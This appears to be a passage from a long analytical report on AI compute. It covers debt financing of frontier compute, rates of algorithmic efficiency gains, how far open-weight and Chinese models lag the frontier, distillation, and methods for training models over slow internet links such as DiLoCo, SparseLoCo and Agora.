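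Anthropic's purchases show how a developer can borrow more than its own record would justify. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that nearly $50 billion of debt funds a programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders.

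If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion is unprotected and carries 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Google similarly backs the rent on five data centres that house the machines.

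Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The lenders' behaviour supports that conclusion, but they made these commitments before share prices fell in the autumn, and the arrangement works only while lenders trust Broadcom's and Google's guarantees more than Anthropic's own credit. Tighter credit would slow frontier development overall, but it would not necessarily make competition more equal. Suppliers would still have reason to guarantee their largest customers' debts, while a small developer or an open project would have to borrow, if it could, on its own credit.

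## Whether algorithmic efficiency lets smaller developers keep up

A developer that cannot borrow as Anthropic does may still manage with less compute. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training recipes and training text, which let them train an equally good model with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a given capability takes, has risen quickly for more than a decade, and much poorer developers can eventually afford capabilities that were once very expensive. But the richest companies also use the better methods, and apply them to much larger training runs.

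### How fast efficiency rises

Researchers measure the combined effect of hardware and better methods as effective compute, which is a training run's actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2023, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP today has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, because a developer in 2023 would have needed that much to get an equally good model.

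For a long time the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla equation in which each parameter and each training token counts for more the later the model appeared:

effective parameters = N × e^(nt), effective data = D × e^(dt)

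Here t is the time in years since the reference date, and n and d are the yearly growth rates. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate n + d. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to three. Growth in compute still improved the models more than better methods did over those years.

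The fit treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient, which they are not. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

Most newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI now rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. By comparing these scores with training compute, it finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked the statistical result by looking for models that had matched an earlier one with less compute. These gave a central estimate of tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

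The highest well-known estimate, a 60-fold gain per year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* draws a line through each model that reached it with less compute than any before, then averages the slopes. A few odd models can distort such lines. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Over a full year, that rate would give a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. Wasteful models can also inflate the estimate, because matching them with less compute is much easier than improving on the most efficient model. A reader of the essay's version on the forum LessWrong objected that the 60-fold result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used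 a great deal of compute to make up for poor methods.

The cost of running models has also fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.22-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper chips. This is similar to the 2024 training estimate, but that may be a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that such figures measure different things, and attributes much of the saving in running costs to small models that learn from large ones.

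Ho's best guess in 2026 was that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. Nobody can narrow these ranges much while developers keep their training compute secret.

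### What happens to the gap

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability each year. Developers with the largest budgets can then reach capabilities that nobody had before, and they have moved further ahead by the time a small developer matches their earlier ones.

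Suppose a small developer has a thousandth of the leader's budget and neither changes its spending. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the small developer can afford the leader's present model after

ln(1000) / ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years

If a dollar also buys 1.37 times as much computing each year because chips improve, the wait falls to ln(1000) / ln(3 × 1.37), or about 4.9 years. Other rates, again with chips improving 1.37-fold, give these waits:

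| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait with a thousandth of the budget | Wait with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI's statistical estimate) | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess in 2026) | 2.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.6 years | 0.5 years |

Leaders have not kept their spending constant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With chips improving 1.37-fold, spending on those runs must have grown about 3.65-fold. If it continues to do so while the small developer's budget stays fixed, the wait for the model that the leader trains in year T becomes

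(ln 1000 + T × ln 3.65) / ln(3 × 1.37)

Each year of the leader's growth adds about 11 months to the time the small developer needs to match the leader's latest model. The small developer would match today's frontier model after 4.9 years, but it would need 9.5 years to match the model the leader trains five years from now.

If the smaller developer raises its spending as fast as the leader, the lag stays constant and is much shorter, because the smaller developer's growing budget also helps it reach any fixed target. With both budgets growing 3.65-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget trails by ten months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and by seven months if it improves tenfold. The lag in months is therefore a poor guide to the gap in compute unless one also knows how fast both sides are growing.

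Pilz and colleagues add that the leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since. In trading and lawsuits, however, being slightly better than the opponent can decide who wins, so a small lead may matter a great deal.

### The argument that the meek will catch up

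Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a growing lead in compute will eventually hardly matter, because returns to compute diminish. In their model, two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every later run, while the leader spends 3.57 times as much each year. For both, methods improve 2.8-fold a year and chips 1.4-fold. With a scaling exponent of 0.155, the difference between their losses after t years is

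gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The 3.92 is the combined yearly improvement in methods and chips, and the 14 is that number multiplied by the leader's growth in spending. The gap starts at zero, peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, and falls to 0.09 after ten, even though the leader by then spends over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. An older, smaller scaling exponent delays the peak to about ten years but does not remove it.

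Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also convert loss into MMLU scores and find the same rise and fall. On a harder version of the test, they found that the gap between the best models available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens and the best at any price had narrowed quickly. Their evidence on training budgets is much weaker. They used parameter counts as a proxy for budgets and found a constant or growing gap, but called the data inconclusive.

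How well smaller developers keep up depends on which comparison matters to users. In this model, the difference in loss shrinks but the ratio grows, and after ten years the smaller developer's reducible loss is about seven times the leader's. If customers care about how often a model makes avoidable mistakes, the leader has pulled further ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson calculate how much text an ideal observer would have to read to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts it better. The amount is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, which is 13 tokens when the difference peaks and only 30 after ten years. An AI agent writes thousands of tokens in one programming task, so small differences can add up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also calculate that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

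The model also assumes that both developers' AI systems learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the model holds for reinforcement learning, where an AI system can go beyond its human examples. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, so the argument is weakest for the abilities developers now compete on.

### Learning from the leader's models

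Followers can gain efficiency through distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but this is of little use to the leader. Strictly, distillation means copying the stronger model's probabilities for every token, but most people now use the word for any training on another model's answers. The stronger model has already found good ways to solve the problems, so the follower's model can imitate them instead of discovering them through compute-intensive trial and error.

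The savings can be very large on a narrow test. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On an easier mathematics test, the 7-billion model scored only 4.5 points below R1.

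Distillation needs little data. About four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times less.

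A student model that only imitates its teacher will not overtake it, and may do well on the tests its developer had in mind but badly elsewhere. Followers still have to build reinforcement learning environments and pay for the trial and error involved. The leaders can also restrict access to their best models, which would leave others with nothing current to imitate. Published compute figures for distilled models are misleading because they usually leave out the compute someone else used to train the teacher.

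### How far behind the followers are

Chinese developers have produced strong models with far less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, which R1 approached within months. In the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 on the ECI after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times as much. The two scores are within each other's margin of error. Grok 4 scored 147 with 86 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, but that gap reflects xAI's methods in 2025 more than Moonshot's.

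Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, Epoch identified the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. The score gap averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier study found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

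The true lag is probably longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models. The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

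The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short security tasks. It got as far as a model almost seven months older on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. AISI warns that the newer result does not show whether open-weight models can repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber at its release but significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

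In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But Amodei's estimate concerned cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's October measurement falls at the low end of his range.

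The gap between leading developers and followers also changes over time, so a single measurement may overstate or understate it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer makes an advance, such as reasoning or agents, and pulls ahead until others work out how it was done. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

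These lags measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal only if both progress at the same speed. If the leader gains 16 ECI points a year and the follower gains 12, an eight-point gap means that the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago, and that the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's present level.

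### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculations so far assume that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining small models without the main improvements of the past decade. Multiplying the savings from each improvement on its own gave a 21.7-fold saving, but all of them together saved only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000-fold over the same years.

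Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer. LSTMs, the leading language models until 2017, read a text one token after another. The Transformer, which Google introduced that year, compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. In their results, as Epoch AI describes them, the Transformer was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied this efficiency advantage by about 2.6.

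Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer cuts the compute needed 352-fold, Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and data cuts it 3.7-fold, and improvements that work equally well at every scale cut it 2.6-fold. Together they cut it about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. A developer still working at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps 20-fold from better algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold it could expect from better chips.

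On this evidence, part of what looks like yearly progress in methods is really a reward for growing. A developer whose compute stands still collects much less of it than the threefold calculation promised. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100, a leader with T = 1,000 has a capability of 100,000, and a follower with T = 1 has a capability of 1. Doubling A doubles the leader's capability but leaves the follower's unchanged. The paper also offers an explanation more favorable to small developers. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A search for methods that suit small runs could therefore do better than past results suggest.

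The experiments were tiny, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation from them covers about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs may also look worse than they are, because nobody has tuned them as thoroughly as Transformers. Kimi K2.5 took about six million times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and at that scale a follower already has most of the Transformer's advantage. Scale-dependence is therefore a much bigger handicap for a university laboratory than for a company with a tenth of OpenAI's budget.

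Better data may help small and large developers more evenly. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained models using the best public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two suspect that careful text selection helps small models most, because large ones can absorb mediocre text without much harm. But their recipes and data together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, the developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would wait nine years instead of 4.9, even as chips improve. The experiment used easy multiple-choice tests and left out private data, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the full rate is probably well above 1.57-fold a year.

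### The cost of finding better methods

A small developer needs compute to test any new methods it invents. OpenAI's Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. The reverse problem may be worse for small developers, because a method that works only in large runs can look useless in the runs they can afford. For example, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

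Developers with limited compute have nevertheless produced good ideas. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while reading long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A developer with small runs can also take risks that would be reckless in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI still expects developers with more compute to innovate faster. These developers pay junior researchers roughly twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

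Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But the leading developers no longer publish most of their best methods, so others have to work out the details from hints, departing staff and their own experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if copying were enough. Even a developer that learned a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Larger developers can also copy smaller ones. When DeepSeek publishes an idea, OpenAI can use it on ten times as many chips.

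AI systems that do research could make compute matter even more. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to write code and run experiments, and can use that model before outsiders can. There are early signs that AI is speeding up development. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the share of working days when contributors added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. According to Globaia, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, though METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

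If the leader's efficiency improved at double the usual pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. A follower still improving threefold a year would fall behind by another factor of three each year, even if its share of the world's compute stayed the same. Followers would recover some of that ground through leaks and distillation, and they can rent the leaders' public coding agents. There may also be a limit to how much a company can speed up research by adding AI workers, since somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues in a July report that this could hold back progress even with millions of automated researchers. Such a limit would reduce the advantage of owning more chips, but for now the leaders can still put additional chips to good use.

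### Why a short lag and concentrated compute can coexist

The developers that keep the open-weight lag short have large budgets, though much smaller ones than OpenAI and Anthropic. At about $2 per H100-equivalent hour, renting the compute to train Kimi K2.5 would cost around $8 million, excluding experiments, salaries and failed runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. By the earlier calculation, that gap implies a lag of seven to ten months if both sides grow equally fast. The observed lag is four to seven months, and distillation and copying can plausibly explain the difference without any unusual talent for efficiency. Nothing here suggests that a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute could keep the lag as short.

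The followers also depend indirectly on the leaders' compute. When a Chinese developer distils Claude or repeats an experiment because OpenAI has shown that it works, it benefits from chips that Anthropic and OpenAI paid for. The short lag shows how quickly capabilities spread once someone has developed them, but the followers might have taken much longer to reach them without a leader.

Open weights do not make ownership of the chips less concentrated. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home graphics card match the frontier of up to a year earlier. But the largest open-weight models need data centre hardware, which most users rent or pay someone else to rent.

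Companies that release model weights can stop doing so. Meta kept its first new model of 2026 closed, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of that generation, and Alibaba has moved towards closed releases. If Moonshot and Z.ai also stopped releasing weights, an independent project continuing from where Kimi K2.5 left off would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a comparable training run, and several times that for experiments.

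## How a model can be trained over slow internet links

An independent project that gathered that much compute from many separate owners would have to connect their machines over the ordinary internet. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits a second. A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows what that speed would mean for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, if the nodes exchanged full 32-bit gradients after every step:

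time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The factor of 2 accounts for sending gradients out and getting averages back. DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps to train, so the exchanges at every step would alone take about 5,000 years. To fit them into 100 days, the nodes would have to cut their traffic nearly 20,000-fold.

Engineers can make the nodes exchange data less often, shrink each message, or give each node only part of the model. All three methods change the mathematics of training, so they can produce a worse model for the same compute.

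### Many steps between exchanges

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method in which nodes rarely exchange data. Each node holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text for H steps before contacting the others. The Google DeepMind paper *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and mostly set H to 500.

During those steps each node runs an inner optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual choice for language models. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of that weight's next change. Node i then subtracts its new weights, θᵢ, from the shared weights it started with, θ:

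Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The result is the node's pseudo-gradient. It has one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient, but covers H steps of training instead of one. The k nodes average their pseudo-gradients, and an outer optimiser applies the average to the shared weights:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting 0.08 from 1.00 gives 0.92, the plain average of the two nodes' weights. Plain averaging did poorly in DeepMind's experiments, so DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead. Momentum adds a running total of the pseudo-gradients from earlier rounds, with older ones counting less, which moves the shared model further in directions that recur.

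The team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. With eight nodes and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary synchronised training with the same compute and number of steps. Spending that compute on eight times as many steps in sequence gave 14.72, but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters.

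With 500 local steps, the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example would shrink to about ten. The traffic would still come in bursts, because DiLoCo's nodes exchange all the weights at once and wait for the result. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanges them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, the nodes exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250.

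Nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives several steps later, each node blends it with its own newer version. The team also cut every number in the messages to four bits and saw no loss of quality.

In a simulation of training models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second between sites were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second. Larger models did not need faster links, because each step takes longer and leaves more time for sending data. The real training runs were much smaller than the simulated ones, with two nodes and at most 4 billion parameters.

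DiLoCo needs more memory on every node than ordinary training, which stores three numbers per weight: the weight itself and AdamW's two averages. DiLoCo adds the last shared value and the outer momentum, which raises the total by two-thirds. A node can keep most of the extra numbers in cheaper main memory until it needs them.

Holding the whole model in memory is a bigger obstacle. The basic three numbers for each parameter take 12 bytes, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1.2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of fifteen H100s. A home graphics card with 24 gigabytes can hold two billion parameters at most.

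### What each extra node costs

The nodes' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging more copies can waste more of the work. Charles, Teston and colleagues measured this at Google in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained many models on the same number of tokens with and without DiLoCo, and the DiLoCo nodes exchanged data every 30 steps. The table shows how DiLoCo changed the loss compared with ordinary training.

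| Parameters | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo can beat ordinary training because its outer momentum helps even on a single node, where it saves no communication. The penalty for adding nodes shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues fitted equations separately for each number of nodes, and these imply that eight nodes would match ordinary training at around ten billion parameters. But the equations also predict a small advantage for four nodes at ten billion, and the actual run had a small penalty, so it isn't safe to assume that the penalty disappears in very large models.

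A loss 1% higher sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly with compute that making up the difference is expensive. Charles and colleagues also fitted a single equation to all their DiLoCo results, with N parameters and M nodes:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

In the experiments, the number of training tokens rises in proportion to model size N, so compute rises as N². Reaching the same loss with M nodes instead of one therefore takes M^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.236, times as much compute. With eight nodes, it takes 1.6 times as much. Epoch AI interprets the same experiments as showing that going from one node to eight raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes raises it by the same factor, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre.

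The equation gives a penalty closer to ninefold at 10,000 nodes. In the 2.4-billion-parameter results, the penalty for going from one node to eight is about 1.35-fold, and extrapolating from those results alone gives about fourfold at 10,000 nodes. All these figures extrapolate a trend measured on up to eight nodes by three more orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI calls its own version naive.

The original DiLoCo experiments went up to 64 nodes, though only with the 150-million-parameter model. Each new node brought its own compute and text, but going from 8 nodes to 64 improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Some of that waste would also occur in a data centre, because ordinary training gains little from ever larger batches, but the result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to train with thousands of volunteers.

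### Sending fewer bits

To train the largest models over home connections, nodes must send smaller messages as well as take more local steps between exchanges. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, nodes training DeepSeek-V3 with 300 steps between exchanges needed 1.7 gigabits a second, 28 times the typical home upload speed, to spend even half their time computing.

SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, sends only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. After 30 local steps, each node calculates its pseudo-gradient Δ and adds the changes that earlier rounds left unsent, e:

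message = Q(top-k(0.95e + Δ))

new e = 0.95e + Δ − message

Top-k selection keeps the k values furthest from zero and drops the rest. Q is quantisation, which rounds the surviving values to fit each into very few bits. Whatever the node drops or rounds away goes into e, a step known as error feedback. If a weight changes slightly in the same direction every round, those changes add up in e until they are large enough to send.

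The node divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and selects 64 values from each. It sends 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2¹² is 4,096:

compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

full block at 32 bits per value: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

saving: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146-fold

Most of the message records positions. A more compact code could shorten each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that the encoding took too long. The message is 73 times smaller than it would be if it contained every value as a 16-bit number. Since the nodes also exchange data only every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times less data than if they sent full 32-bit gradients at every step.

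Error feedback doesn't recover everything. Because e shrinks by 5% each round, a steady change of size d can never build up a balance of more than 20d (d divided by 0.05), so a small but persistent change may never become large enough to send. Lidin and colleagues nevertheless say that SparseLoCo outperforms a version of DiLoCo that sends uncompressed messages.

Compression without such a memory can make a model much worse. In a Google test on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit pseudo-gradients raised the loss by 0.09%, but 2-bit ones raised it by 32% and 1-bit ones by 83%. Google rounded every value and describes no error feedback, which probably explains why two bits worked for SparseLoCo but not in this test.

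Lidin and colleagues report that their nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged data for 70 seconds, at no more than 110 megabits a second up and 500 down. These figures are inconsistent, because at 896 bits per 4,096 weights, the pseudo-gradient of a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits a second. The times would make much more sense if the speeds were in megabytes a second. In that case, the nodes had far better connections than a home does, and the exchange is weaker evidence about what home users could do.

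Every node also has to download every other node's messages, because SparseLoCo's nodes do the averaging themselves. With 20 nodes, each downloads nearly 40 gigabytes per round. With 1,000 nodes, each would download about 2 terabytes, so a much larger network would need another way to combine the updates.

For the 671-billion-parameter example, a home user with SparseLoCo would spend about 220 days uploading over the whole run, which is slow but no longer absurd. But the user would also need a machine that can hold the entire model. For a model only a ninth of that size, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data centre chips.

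### Splitting the model between machines

Pipeline parallelism, a method used in data centres, gives each machine a few consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage sends its results, called activations, to the next stage as one list of numbers per token. In the backward pass, gradients of the same size travel the other way. Each machine needs memory only for its own stage, but it now has to exchange data for every token.

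SWARM, a method that Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, relies on an observation called the square-cube law. If a model's layers are d numbers wide, each stage sends d numbers per token to the next. The computation per token within a stage grows with d², because the sides of its weight matrices are proportional to d. Doubling the width therefore doubles the data sent but quadruples the computation, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network.

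In each training step, a stage with 1.2 billion parameters and a width of 4,096 sends activations forward and gradients back, which at 16 bits per number comes to 131,072 bits per token. A 60-megabit connection can carry 458 tokens a second. An H100 could process about 55,000, so it would be busy less than 1% of the time. Doubling the width raises that to 1.7%, so the square-cube law helps, but not nearly enough on home connections at these sizes.

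Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, closes most of the remaining gap by compressing the activations. Its system, described in *What is Agora?*, confines the activations to a low-rank subspace at the boundaries between stages. If every list of 4,096 numbers is a mixture of the same 41 fixed patterns, a machine can send 41 numbers, the amount of each pattern, instead of all 4,096, and the next machine can rebuild the full list. Pluralis reports a 100-fold saving. With that saving, the connection in the example above could carry about 46,000 tokens a second and keep the H100 busy more than 80% of the time.

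The subspace limits what one stage can send to the next, so the model has to learn to work within that limit. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained this way performed only slightly worse than a centrally trained reference. This is encouraging, but a larger model may need more patterns.

The system, also called Agora, divides the 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages. At 12 bytes per weight, the whole model would take about 103 gigabytes before activations, but one stage takes about 15, which fits on a good home graphics card. Because no participant holds all the weights, none can take a copy of the model.

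Agora assigns several machines to each stage, and they have to keep their copies of its weights similar. They do this by averaging a small fraction of the weights at a time while training continues. Following SWARM, the system sends each batch through whichever machines are available, so it gives fast machines more work and skips failed ones. A stage with too few machines holds up all the others, so Agora assigns new machines to the stages that are short of them.

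In controlled tests with models of about 1 billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated machines whose speeds differed by a factor of ten. Quality fell when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered after the system removed machines that kept failing. On a public network, the pooled machines processed 63% as many tokens per unit of compute as a central H100 cluster.

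*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method intended to avoid all the traffic between stages. Each worker trains one block of layers on its own task, which is to recover the correct answer from the preceding text and a copy of the answer blurred with random noise. Different blocks specialise in different amounts of noise. To produce text, the system starts from pure noise and runs the blocks in order, each removing some of the noise.

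BlockTrain reached a loss of 1.36 on a small test of predicting text one byte at a time, compared with 1.32 for an ordinary model. In simulations of slow networks, its quality depended on how many updates arrived before the deadline. Accepting 86% of updates gave almost the same loss as waiting for all of them (1.913 against 1.910), while accepting 22% gave 2.29. These models have only about a dozen layers, and nobody knows whether separately trained blocks can learn the long chains of reasoning that make large models useful.

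### Carrying on when machines fail

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, one broken or slow node can hold up all the others. Large data centres have the same problem. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and one of 1.2 million every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting each part of the cluster run at its own pace.

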